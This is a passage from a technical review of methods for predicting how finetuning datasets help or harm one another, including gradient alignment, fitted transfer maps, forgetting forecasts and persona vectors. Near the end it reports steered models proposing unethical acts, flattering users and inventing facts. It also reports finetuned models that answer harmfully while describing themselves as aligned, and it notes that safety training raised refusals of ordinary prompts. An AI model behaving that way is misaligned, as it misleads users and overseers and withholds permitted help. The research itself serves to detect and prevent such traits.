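Simple models make it possible to vary the similarity of inputs and the similarity of answers separately, and to calculate the result of complete training rather than one step. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, analysed a linear network that learns one task and then another. In each task, one random matrix turns a few hidden variables into inputs and another turns them into target outputs. Let $\rho_{\text{in}}$ be the correlation between the two tasks' input matrices and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ the correlation between their output matrices. When the hidden variables are far fewer than the inputs, the average results are

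$$\text{transfer}=\rho_{\text{in}}\,(2\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho_{\text{in}}),$$

$$\text{retention}=1-\rho_{\text{in}}^2\,(\rho_{\text{in}}^2-2\rho_{\text{in}}\rho_{\text{out}}+1).$$

Transfer is how well the network does on the second task after learning only the first. Retention is how well it does on the first task after learning the second. In both cases, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative value is worse than an untrained network. Some representative values are:

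| Input similarity | Output similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.63 | −0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Similar inputs with dissimilar outputs are by far the worst combination, even though the tasks in that row have positively correlated inputs and outputs. The network responds strongly to familiar inputs, and here most of that response is wrong. Its response to unfamiliar inputs is weak, so it can add little error.

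The transfer formula also implies that transfer is harmful exactly when $\rho_{\text{in}}$ exceeds $2\rho_{\text{out}}$. If the output similarity is 0.3, transfer is 0.09 at an input similarity of 0.3, zero at 0.6 and −0.27 at 0.9. Making the inputs more alike first helps and then hurts. The point where transfer becomes negative depends on the output similarity, so no threshold on input similarity alone could separate helpful pairs from harmful ones.

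*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) found that when tasks depend on similar features, forgetting is greatest at intermediate similarity. In Hiratani's formula, when the tasks have identical output rules, retention is also lowest at an intermediate input similarity, 0.5. Retention there is still 0.94, so the loss is small compared with the damage from mismatched outputs.

These formulas describe sequential training of a linear network, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to a language model trained on a mixture of datasets. But Hiratani found the same qualitative pattern in a network trained on images of digits. Rearranging the pixels between tasks left retention high, while changing the outputs pushed both transfer and retention below chance.

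*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies joint training, which is closer to training on a mixture of datasets. In its linear model, a shared module compresses every task's inputs to $r$ numbers, and each task has its own output weights. If $r$ is at least the number of tasks, each task can have its own dimension and there is an optimal solution with no transfer, so both help and harm require limited shared capacity.

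With $r=1$, the tasks have to share a single direction in the input space. Even two tasks with exactly opposite rules can share it, since one of them can use a negative output weight. Transferability scores also assume that each task can set its own output weights, but a language model has one output layer for all its data.

Wu and colleagues also show that when a model with limited capacity is trained to completion, similar rules don't guarantee that one task will help another. They gave two tasks rules with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Training on the source task improved performance on the target when the inputs of both tasks varied along the same directions. When the source inputs varied mainly along other directions, joint training made the target worse unless the source had very many examples. This happened because the shared direction fitted the aspects of the rule that mattered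 for the source rather than those that mattered for the target.

Wu and colleagues' theorem on when a source helps is too strict to be much use in practice. It requires the sine of the angle between the two rules, multiplied by the condition number of the target's inputs, to be at most 1/3. The condition number is the ratio between the greatest and least stretch that the input matrix produces. If it is 10, the rules must lie within about 2 degrees of each other. In the experiment with a cosine of 0.96, the values they suggest give a product of around 28, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

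### Gradient alignment as a predictor

Gradients combine the similarity of examples with their output errors, so gradient alignment is a natural replacement for similarity. Its first well-known use was to correct conflicts during training. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes the method PCGrad, which counts two tasks' gradients as conflicting if their cosine is negative. It then removes the conflicting component from each:

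$$g_A\leftarrow g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B.$$

For example, the gradients $g_A=(1,0)$ and $g_B=(-0.5,1)$ have an inner product of −0.5, so they conflict. PCGrad changes $g_A$ to $(0.8,0.4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. It checks for conflict at every step, so no forecast is necessary. Sadrieh notes the criticism that ordinary training matches such methods once developers tune the task weights, and that the reported gains came from poorly tuned baselines.

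Sadrieh's measurements show that whether gradients conflict depends on how one defines conflict. When the same example appeared with differently worded prompts, the cosines between the gradients were consistently positive and fairly high, but for 57% of the trainable weights, at least two of the wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Disagreement on individual weights therefore appears normal even among examples that teach the same thing, so the sign of the overall inner product is a better indicator of whether one dataset will harm another.

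LESS, a 2024 method, uses gradients to choose data before the main training run. It selects training examples whose gradients align with those of a few examples from the target task, after compressing the gradients by random projection to save memory. This is close to predicting which data will help, but LESS, like task embeddings, only has to rank candidates.

*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that gradients and embeddings measure different things. For 500 sentence pairs from a standard benchmark for similarity of meaning, the paper compares the cosine between the embeddings with the cosine between the LoRA gradients in Llama 2 7B. The two were poorly correlated, though the paper gives only a scatter plot and no coefficient. The benchmark consists of sentences rather than prompts with answers, so the comparison doesn't test what happens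 when similar prompts have conflicting answers. But it does make it doubtful that text similarity can replace gradient similarity to save compute.

They also tested whether the difference matters for training. They divided a mixture of finance, fiction, code and maths data into groups, trained a separate adapter on each group, and used a small classifier to choose an adapter for each test question. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 59.1% when grouping by gradients, 53.3% when grouping by embeddings, and 48.1% with a single adapter for all the data. Some of the gradient groups combined subjects, such as finance and code. On school maths problems, the advantage over embeddings was much smaller (54.7% against 53.1%). An earlier method that also grouped by gradients, but compressed them first, scored 52.4% on those problems. Gradients seem to be the better basis for grouping, but some of the improvement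 may come from other features of the method.

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) works with whole datasets, which makes its method, MERIT, more relevant to mixtures. MERIT averages the gradients of up to 200 examples from each dataset at the starting weights and computes the cosine between every pair of averages. It then finds the main axes of disagreement and splits the datasets along them into two, four or eight groups. It trains a separate copy of the model on each group and averages the copies' weights. Storing the gradients PCGrad would need for 136 tasks exceeded the memory of eight A100 processors, whereas MERIT measures each dataset only once.

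In a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, the average score on eight benchmarks was 57.0 with MERIT, 54.5 with eight random groups and 54.3 with ordinary joint training. The comparison with random groups matters most because both methods use the same number of groups and the same averaging. However, nearly half of MERIT's 2.5-point advantage over random groups comes from a single benchmark of open-ended replies, on which MERIT scored 52.0 and random groups 42.2. Joint training on many tasks with short answers had made the model's replies short and generic, so the cosines may have detected mainly a conflict between short and long answers.

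The advantage of choosing groups by gradient almost disappeared with text alone. On 66 language tasks, a different 3-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4 with MERIT, 58.3 with the same number of random groups, and 57.6 with joint training, so most of the gain came from splitting and averaging.

Even the result with images tests forecasting only indirectly. According to Choi and Kim's theory, averaging helps more when the groups pull the model in different directions, particularly directions in which the loss curves steeply. So MERIT could succeed even if its cosines don't accurately predict how much any one dataset harms another. A direct test would compare the cosine for each pair of datasets with the change in performance after training on that pair.

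### Changes after the first step

Gradient alignment is a measurement at one set of weights, and finetuning takes many steps. The next term in the calculation already shows what it can miss:

$$L_A(\theta-\eta g_B)-L_A(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_B^\top H_A\,g_B.$$

Here $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes its curvature. If the model has just finished learning A, $g_A$ is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. B can still damage A, but only through the curvature term and later steps. Alignment is therefore least informative about forgetting after training on A and before training on B, which is when a developer would want to predict it.

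The output errors also change quickly. In the two-option example with a hidden-state product of 0.9, let A teach compliance and B teach refusal. If the model initially refuses with a probability of 0.99 on both prompts, the inner product of the gradients is only −0.018, because the model already gives B's answer. Once A has raised the probability of compliance to 0.5, the inner product is −0.45, 25 times as large. The cosine would reveal the conflict from the start because it ignores the lengths of the gradients, but it wouldn't show how strong the conflict is or how it will grow. Even the cosine is meaningless for a model's own sampled answers, because their average gradient starts near zero.

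The kernel $K$ seems more stable. In the digit experiment, the ranking of which digits influenced each other most stayed roughly the same after the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data, and Lu and colleagues saw little change during safety training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) similarly treats it as reasonable to assume that relative influence stays about the same from pretraining to later training. One could therefore probably make a better forecast by measuring $K$ once and recalculating the output errors step by step as the predicted probabilities change. This simulation could predict that B's opposition will grow in the example above. It would miss cases in which training changes $K$ by teaching the model to tell the prompts apart, as Lu and colleagues' added stage did.

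### Symmetry and the choice of optimiser

The inner product of $g_A$ and $g_B$ is the same in either order, so it predicts that a small step on B changes A's loss by the same amount as an equal step on A changes B's loss. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* states this symmetry as a theorem about one-step influence. Siboni and Rostami's measurements show that the symmetry often fails on real datasets.

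The symmetry holds only for the loss on the training answers after one small step of plain gradient descent. In the digit experiment, influence on the full set of predicted probabilities wasn't strictly symmetric, because each image had its own predictions and output error. The curvature term isn't symmetric either, since A's loss may curve steeply along B's gradient while B's loss is nearly flat along A's gradient.

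The optimiser can change the sign of the effect. Most finetuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Take $g_A=(3,-1)$ and $g_B=(1,10)$. Their inner product is −7, so a gradient descent step on B would raise A's loss. Adam's first step on B is instead $-\eta(1,1)$, which lowers A's loss by $2\eta$. Its first step on A is $-\eta(1,-1)$, which raises B's loss by $9\eta$. The two effects have opposite signs, although the cosine between the gradients is the same negative number in both cases. A forecast should therefore compare A's gradient with the update the optimiser would make on B, rather than with B's raw gradient.

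### Loss on the training answers and behaviour

Counteraction concerns behaviour on test prompts, which may be quite different from the prompts in A. So a developer can replace $g_A$ with $g_T$, the gradient of the loss on test prompts paired with desired answers, such as harmless replies. A positive $g_T\cdot g_B$ means that a step on B makes those answers more likely. This method handles test prompts that neither dataset covers, but someone has to write the desired answers, and the result depends on their wording.

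A harmless reply can take many forms, but the loss measures only the probability of the one in the test set. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the loss on the reference answer was still improving late in training while equally acceptable rephrasings were becoming less likely. Conversely, a model can learn to give good answers that don't resemble the reference. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, the data that gave the lower loss often gave worse test performance.

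Behaviour can also change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. Many tests, including Lu and colleagues', always use the model's most likely next token. With two options, raising the probability of a harmless reply from 0.05 to 0.45 lowers the loss by 2.2, but the model still gives the harmful reply every time. Raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04 but changes the reply. During safety training, Lu and colleagues saw a similar hidden shift, in which the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% although the overall quality of the model's replies didn't suffer.

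## Interference measured between capability datasets

Gradient alignment describes the first small step of training, but developers care about the finished model. Several groups have measured how ordinary capability datasets affect each other's results after full finetuning. Datasets that look alike often harm each other, and the most accurate forecasts of these effects so far use results from other training runs instead of distances between datasets.

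### Sentiment datasets that help and harm each other

Krishna and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time, with 10,000 examples each, and tested every resulting model on ten tasks. Three of the datasets contain reviews labelled by sentiment. Flipkart and Amazon are online shops, and IMDB collects film reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Finetuned on | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
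|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.55 | 31.80 | 51.45 |
| Flipkart | 92.65 | 38.70 | 77.15 |
| Amazon | 39.95 | 61.25 | 69.05 |
| IMDB | 85.55 | 31.40 | 91.45 |

Finetuning on film reviews raised accuracy on Flipkart by 22 points, while finetuning on Amazon product reviews, which one would expect to be closer to the Flipkart data, lowered it by 23.6 points. A toxic-text detection dataset helped nearly as much as the film reviews, raising accuracy to 83.90%.

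These figures measure each finetuned model's change from the starting model, so they show how one dataset affects a skill the model already had. If a model were finetuned on a mixture of Amazon and Flipkart reviews, the Flipkart examples would counteract the damage, and Flipkart performance would probably fall much less.

One proposed cause is class balance. Of the Flipkart reviews, 81.2% are positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral. A model that called every review positive would score about 81%, so much of the rise to 85.55% could come from predicting positive more often. Amazon's reviews are spread evenly over five star ratings, which could make a model predict positive less often. The two datasets also use different scales, so a model could judge a review's sentiment correctly and still give the wrong label.

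Krishna and colleagues isolated the effect of class balance only for the Flipkart training set. When they raised its share of negative reviews from about 20% to 50%, accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.15% to 57.80%, and accuracy on Amazon didn't change. This is good evidence that class balance can have a large effect even when the subject stays the same. On toxicity, they report a rise from 39.10% to 50.05%, but their main results give 49.10% for the unbalanced version, which would make the gain less than a point. Because they didn't vary the balance of the Amazon data, class balance remains only a plausible explanation for the 23.6-point drop.

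The drop on IMDB is odd. Half of its reviews are negative, so a balanced training set should suit it better. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to call long reviews negative, since Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones. They didn't test this by equalising the lengths.

The evidence that answer length is a cause is weaker. Training on code improved school maths more than training on arithmetic did, and code answers are closer in length to worked maths solutions than the much shorter arithmetic answers are. But no run changed answer length alone. Short training answers also don't prevent a gain, since training on Flipkart, where an answer is only a few tokens, raised school maths by 4.81 points, more than arithmetic did.

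Text similarity did no better. MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, was very similar to the maths training data, but training on it lowered the school maths score from 9.78% to 9.33%. Flipkart was very different in style, but training on it helped.

The size of the Amazon effect is uncertain. Models trained on correctly labelled Amazon reviews scored 39.95% on Flipkart in the main results but only 15.85% in a separate experiment on the effect of wrong labels. Both scores show clear harm. In the separate experiment, a model trained on deliberately mislabelled reviews scored 16.75%, which suggests that the harm has little to do with what the Amazon labels teach about sentiment.

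### A transfer map fitted to training runs

Krishna and colleagues' datasets differ in subject, source and format. Siboni and Rostami kept the subject nearly constant by having a language model write eight types of task from the same 110 neuroscience papers. The types are fill-in-the-blank items, multiple choice with one correct answer, multiple choice with several, term matching, definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques of research methods. They did 751 finetuning runs on five sizes of Qwen3 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Most runs split a fixed budget of 6,000 examples among several source tasks and leave out the target task.

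They then fitted a linear model for each target $T$. If $M$ is the set of sources in a mixture, and $z_S$ is 1 when $M$ includes source $S$ and 0 otherwise, the predicted accuracy is

$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_S \beta_{S\to T}\,z_S.$$

The transfer map consists of the coefficients after subtracting each target's average. An entry of +5 means that accuracy on the target rises by 5 points when that source replaces an average one.

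This simple model explained 77% of the variation within targets on unseen mixtures for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Mistral. The number of sources in the mixture explained 11% and less than 1%, respectively, so which sources a developer includes matters far more than how many.

Some of the largest effects in Qwen3-32B, in percentage points, are:

| Tasks A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
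| Definitions, multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Definitions, explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |
| Explanations, critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Multi-hop questions, explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Critiques, multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |

In 3 of the 28 pairs, the two directions had opposite signs and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Mistral had 4 such pairs.

Training on critiques nearly cancels the improvement on multi-hop questions from the other sources. Removing critiques accounts for most of the gain predicted for the smaller mixture described earlier, which raised Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy to 34%. Multi-hop questions are also the source that most harms accuracy on critiques. With all seven sources, accuracy on critiques was 8%, about the same as before finetuning, and a selected mixture doubled it.

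Nobody knows why critiques are so harmful. Answer length doesn't explain it, because definitions and critiques have reference answers of similar length, averaging 32 and 37 words, yet definitions help multi-hop questions and critiques hurt them. Across all entries in the maps, answer length barely correlated with the effect.

The scoring rule is a serious limitation. An open-ended answer counts as correct if a text encoder rates its similarity to a reference answer above 0.85. A language model wrote the reference answers, and no people checked the results. Some apparent interference may therefore reflect a change in answer format. After training on all seven sources, 94.4% of Mistral's critiques were longer than one sentence, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. Among single-sentence answers, the selected mixture's advantage fell from 8.56 points to −0.10, though few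 answers remained. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, hardly changed with the same restriction. Interference with multi-hop questions seems real, but the result for Mistral's critiques is doubtful.

### Predictions recorded before training

Siboni and Rostami used the map to choose a mixture for each target, keeping every source that the fitted model predicted would raise accuracy when added. They recorded each chosen mixture's predicted gain over the mixture of all seven sources, then trained both mixtures with three random seeds. In the eight cases where the map predicted a change, its average error was 2.31 points, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. The best single prediction for all eight, chosen after seeing the results, would have had an average error of 4.80.

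In two of the eight cases, both with explanations as the target, the map predicted a small gain but accuracy fell slightly, within the noise. A second test applied the mixtures chosen for Qwen3-32B to the four smaller Qwen3 models. The average prediction error over 12 cases was 2.28 points, compared with 4.64 for predicting no change. This is probably the best evidence that one can predict interference in a mixture before training on it.

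They also compared the map with a selector based on text similarity, which represents each source by the average embedding of its questions and answers and keeps the sources closest to the target. On multi-hop questions and critiques, the selector's mixtures scored 3 to 16 points lower than the map's in the two neuroscience models. With Qwen3-32B and multi-hop questions as the target, the gap was 3.11 points when the selector kept four sources and 12.90 when it kept five, because the fifth was critiques. The two methods scored about the same on explanations. Each comparison used one run per mixture, so the smaller differences may be noise.

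Another competing method ranked sources by how well a model did on the target after training on each source alone. When it used the same number of sources as the map's mixture, it stayed within 2.73 points of the map in all six neuroscience comparisons. The measured effects therefore seem to matter more than the details of the regression. But when the ranking kept five sources instead of three for Mistral's multi-hop questions, it fell 8.42 points behind the map, so a developer also needs to know how many sources to keep.

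The comparison is strong evidence against choosing data by text embeddings. It provides less evidence about other kinds of geometry, because none of the competing selectors used gradients or the hidden states of the model being trained.

Fitting the map takes less compute than testing every mixture when there are many to choose from. Seven sources allow 127 mixtures, which would take about 116 GPU-hours to test at 0.91 GPU-hours per run on Qwen3-32B. In a retrospective test, maps fitted to only 24 runs, or about 22 GPU-hours, achieved 96% of the gain from the full set of runs. A developer with only one pair of datasets doesn't get this saving, because training on A and on the mixture answers the question directly in two runs.

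The map didn't carry over to a second corpus, 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. Entries measured on that corpus correlated at only 0.28 and 0.55 with those from the two neuroscience models. Even mixtures chosen using a map fitted to the abstracts did slightly worse than the widest ones available. The second corpus had a tenth as many test items and much smaller pools of training examples, so the effects may have been too noisy to measure rather than truly different. Either way, a developer would have to fit a new map for a new corpus.

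### Opposite signs and a symmetric gradient account

When A helps B but B hurts A, no symmetric score can equal the effect in both directions. Gradient alignment is symmetric for one small step, but such a case doesn't rule it out at a fixed budget, because adding one source displaces others.

Let $a_{ST}=a_{TS}$ be the benefit that two tasks give each other, and let $\bar a_T$ be the average benefit that $T$ gets from the other tasks. Replacing an average source with $S$ then changes accuracy on $T$ by roughly

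$$\beta_{S\to T}\approx r_T\,(a_{ST}-\bar a_T),$$

where $r_T$ is a positive number that converts benefit into accuracy. Suppose definitions and multi-hop questions give each other a benefit of 4, and the average benefit is 2 for multi-hop questions and 6 for definitions. Definitions are then a better source than average for multi-hop questions, and multi-hop questions are a worse source than average for definitions. With $r_T=1$ the effects are +2 and −2, although each task helps the other equally. Opposite signs can therefore come from displacement alone.

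The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile with symmetry. If $r_T$ is the same number $r$ for every task, then

$$\beta_{S\to T}-\beta_{T\to S}=r\,(\bar a_S-\bar a_T),$$

so the differences between directions must add up across any three tasks. The difference is −8.16 from explanations to multi-hop questions and −6.51 from multi-hop questions to definitions. From explanations to definitions it should therefore be −14.67, but Siboni and Rostami's value is −4.73. Even at the most favourable ends of the three 95% intervals, the figures miss by more than 3 points.

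Allowing $r_T$ to differ between tasks can fix this, but if explanations and multi-hop questions respond equally, accuracy on definitions has to respond only about an eleventh as strongly. Different values of $r_T$ can't fix the measured effects among definitions ($D$), explanations ($E$) and critiques ($C$). Relative to an average source, critiques help definitions, explanations hurt definitions, definitions help explanations, and critiques hurt explanations. If benefits are symmetric, these four signs imply

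$$a_{CD}>\bar a_D>a_{DE}>\bar a_E>a_{CE}.$$

If the effects were symmetric, definitions should help critiques more than explanations do, but the measured effects are +2.33 for definitions and +3.11 for explanations. This is only weak evidence against symmetry because the intervals overlap and the calculation assumes that accuracy responds linearly to the data.

Single-dataset runs provide a cleaner test because no dataset displaces another. Krishna and colleagues found that training on Flipkart raised accuracy on Amazon by 6.90 points, while training on Amazon lowered accuracy on Flipkart by 23.60 points. A symmetric one-step account predicts the same sign in both directions, and a positive conversion factor can't change a sign, so the account fails here, at least as a forecast of accuracy. It may still describe the first step correctly, since these models trained on thousands of examples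 and accuracy also depends on how often a model gives each label.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, found that transfer between benchmarks was asymmetric across nine models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of 11 languages, then tested it on all the others. Training on any of the other three benchmarks improved scores on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved scores on them. Training on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, helped the other benchmarks most, but TruthfulQA scores were also the easiest to damage. TruthfulQA may have helped the others more partly because its training loss was computed over the full sequence, while theirs was computed only over the answer.

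Their results also suggest caution about the sign of any single effect. On a subset of the experiments, LoRA and full finetuning gave nearly the same average change, but they agreed on whether a given effect was positive or negative in only about 67% of cases. When they disagree, a geometric prediction that ignores the training method can't be right about both.

### Fitting loss to small training runs

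Siboni and Rostami's 24 runs each use the full budget, so the saving comes from testing fewer mixtures. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use small runs to choose proportions for much larger ones. They model the validation loss on domain $i$ as

$$L_i=C_i\big(N_i+k_i\,N_{\text{other}}^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from that domain and $N_{\text{other}}$ the number from all other domains. The term with $k_i$ converts other data into an equivalent amount of the domain's own data. $E_i$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and $\beta_i$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks.

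One study started with 660,000 tokens each of instruction following, maths and code, then changed one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times that amount, for 13 runs in total. It used curves fitted to the results to choose mixtures of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens for four models. On average, perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) was 0.66% higher than with the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search. The best proportions changed with the token budget, so an accurate forecast of which dataset to increase may not hold at another scale.

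The formula is useful for setting proportions but models interference poorly. All the other domains share one term, so it can't represent one of them helping while another harms. The fitting runs also vary $N_i$ while holding $N_{\text{other}}$ constant, so they can't determine $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately or show how the effect of other data grows with its amount. Under the fitted values, 1.32 million tokens of maths and code are worth about 340 tokens of instruction-following data. Diminishing returns within each domain probably explain most of the method's success.

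When Li, Liu and Xing reweighted Orca, the collection of general instructions, validation loss didn't track scores on downstream tests, and all the weightings they tried performed about equally.

Small runs can also mislead because the ranking of datasets can depend on the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a pretraining dataset and found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better. They attribute such reversals to the curvature term in the loss, which can outweigh gradient alignment when steps are larger. They propose using a very small learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's results and those of a tuned model with a billion parameters to above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

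This result is encouraging for gradient methods, because a run with very small steps mostly measures gradient alignment summed over training. The summed alignment may therefore predict the ranking of whole pretraining datasets well even if a single measurement at the start does not. However, the rankings use general validation loss, which doesn't show how training on one dataset changes what a model learns from another.

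Researchers who study pretraining mixtures often fit regressions to many small models. *RegMix-D* (2026) reports results with 128 of them, compared with 512 in an earlier method. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), such methods assume that mixtures rank about the same in a larger model. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small models tend to give inaccurate predictions for difficult skills such as maths and code, because they haven't trained enough.

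*Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken and colleagues, 2025) finetunes a separate model on each dataset and combines the models' weights with simple arithmetic, using the merged model as a stand-in for one trained on the mixture. This requires one finetuning run per dataset instead of one per mixture. The paper reports better choices of datasets than earlier selection methods.

Because merging uses a separate run on B, it can't reveal counteraction that appears only once A has begun to change the model, such as the protection that Kaczér and colleagues got from the model's own answers.

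### Forecasting which examples a model forgets

Finetuning on new tasks can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) measured this by finetuning OLMo models separately on each of 85 tasks and recording the rise in loss on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. The results form a matrix in which $z_{ij}$ is the rise in loss on document $j$ after finetuning on task $i$.

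A few patterns account for most of the matrix. They approximate it as

$$z_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}\alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}.$$

With $r=1$, each task has a single strength and each document a single susceptibility, so performance drops most on the same documents whatever the model learns. Setting $r=1$ explained more than half of the variation, and $r=3$ explained about 69%. The pattern was more complex in the newer OLMo 2 models.

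To predict how much a new task will make a model forget, Jin and Ren measure forgetting on 30 documents after training, then estimate it for the other documents using patterns from earlier tasks. The method therefore needs at least the beginning of a finetuning run. In one test, they predicted which previously correct answers an instruction-tuned OLMo model would get wrong. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

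Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A model that just adds one number for the task and one for the example scored 55.8, and a trained comparison of text embeddings scored 55.5. Most of the success evidently comes from knowing which examples are fragile in general. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in transfer between tasks in the same language, where the identity of the target explained 49% of the variance and that of the source only 2%. A distance between two datasets can't capture this well, because fragility is a property of only one of them.

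Jin and Ren also tested directly whether similarity predicts forgetting in OLMo-1B, and found almost no relationship. The correlation with forgetting was −0.05 for word overlap, 0.02 for similarity of hidden states and 0.06 for the inner product of gradients. It was −0.003 for the product of a document's starting gradient with the weight change that training actually produced, which suggests that the starting gradient is a poor guide to the loss after a full run, even when the final weights are known. Two features of the test may have made prediction especially hard: the model had already trained on these documents, so their gradients may have been small, and Jin and Ren compressed the gradients by random projection, which adds noise.

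A measure based on the internal components a model uses for each task predicted interference better. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the components that matter causally for each task and compares them across 24 pairs of tasks. In three models, the more components two tasks shared, the more finetuning on one damaged performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, so the overlap seems to be one cause of the damage. These results support the premise that closeness predicts whether two datasets affect each other, provided that closeness means shared components rather than similar text.

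Forecasts of forgetting can also guide the choice of a second dataset. Jin and Ren interleaved pretraining documents with the new task, usually one small batch every 32 steps, favouring those they expected the model to forget. In most settings this reduced forgetting on other pretraining documents significantly more than interleaving random ones. Choosing documents by gradient inner products was no better than choosing them at random. The better version of the method needs a complete trial run on the new task first, while a version that uses less compute makes its forecast after the first 10% of training.

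## Directions in activation space that stand for a behaviour

A behaviour direction gives each dataset its own signed number, which measures how far the dataset's answers lie towards a named trait such as malice. This avoids two problems with other measures. Text similarity doesn't distinguish help from harm, and no symmetric score fits two datasets that affect each other in opposite ways. The calculation needs only the starting model. The numbers for two datasets are easy to average, but it is much less certain that the behaviour of a model trained on both will follow the average.

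### Extracting a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find such a direction, starting from the name of a trait and a short description. The pipeline writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the model answers questions under both. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the average hidden state at one layer over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The persona vector is

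$$v=\text{mean of }\bar h\text{ with the trait}\;-\;\text{mean of }\bar h\text{ without it}.$$

The subtraction removes what the two groups of answers have in common, as it did for the two toy programs earlier.

The researchers then added the vector to the model's hidden states while it was answering, which is known as steering. The "evil" vector made the model propose unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. The vectors therefore influence behaviour and don't merely accompany it. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concentrated on these three traits, with some tests of politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. (Adding a vector during training can also keep a model from acquiring the trait.)

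One trait name may refer to several directions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. For 92% of test questions, the model trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries. But when asked whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI was more like itself, it always chose the aligned one. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful answers and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, so a projection onto one would give almost no information about the other. A developer should build the vector from examples of the behaviour the later test will measure.

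### Projection difference

The obvious way to score a dataset is to project its answers onto $v$, but the subject of the prompts can affect the result. Answers to questions about crime might lie further along the "evil" vector than answers about gardening, even when both are harmless. Projection difference corrects for this by comparing each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the starting model itself gives to the same prompt:

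$$\Delta P(D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v\cdot\big[\bar h(x_i,y_i)-\bar h(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

A positive value means that the dataset's answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do.

Anthropic tested this on datasets it had built to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and on others with flawed answers in ordinary subjects. Training on wrong solutions to school maths problems, for example, raised all three traits. Projection difference, measured before training, predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random samples. This held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless, such as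 answers to vague requests, which promoted hallucination.

To convert a projection difference into a behaviour score, a developer needs the results of earlier training runs on other datasets with the same starting model. Even the sign of the raw difference isn't fully reliable, because an extracted vector may contain a generic component that almost any finetuning data would align with.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how the measure relates to gradients. They ask how training on one example changes the projection of a test prompt's hidden state onto $v$. Apart from curvature and a sign convention, the effect is

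$$v^\top M\,\nabla_h L,$$

where $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state. The matrix $M$ measures how strongly a change learned on the training example carries over to the test prompt, much like the kernel $K$ in the one-step calculation. Projection difference replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, and the gradient with the gap between the training answer and the model's own.

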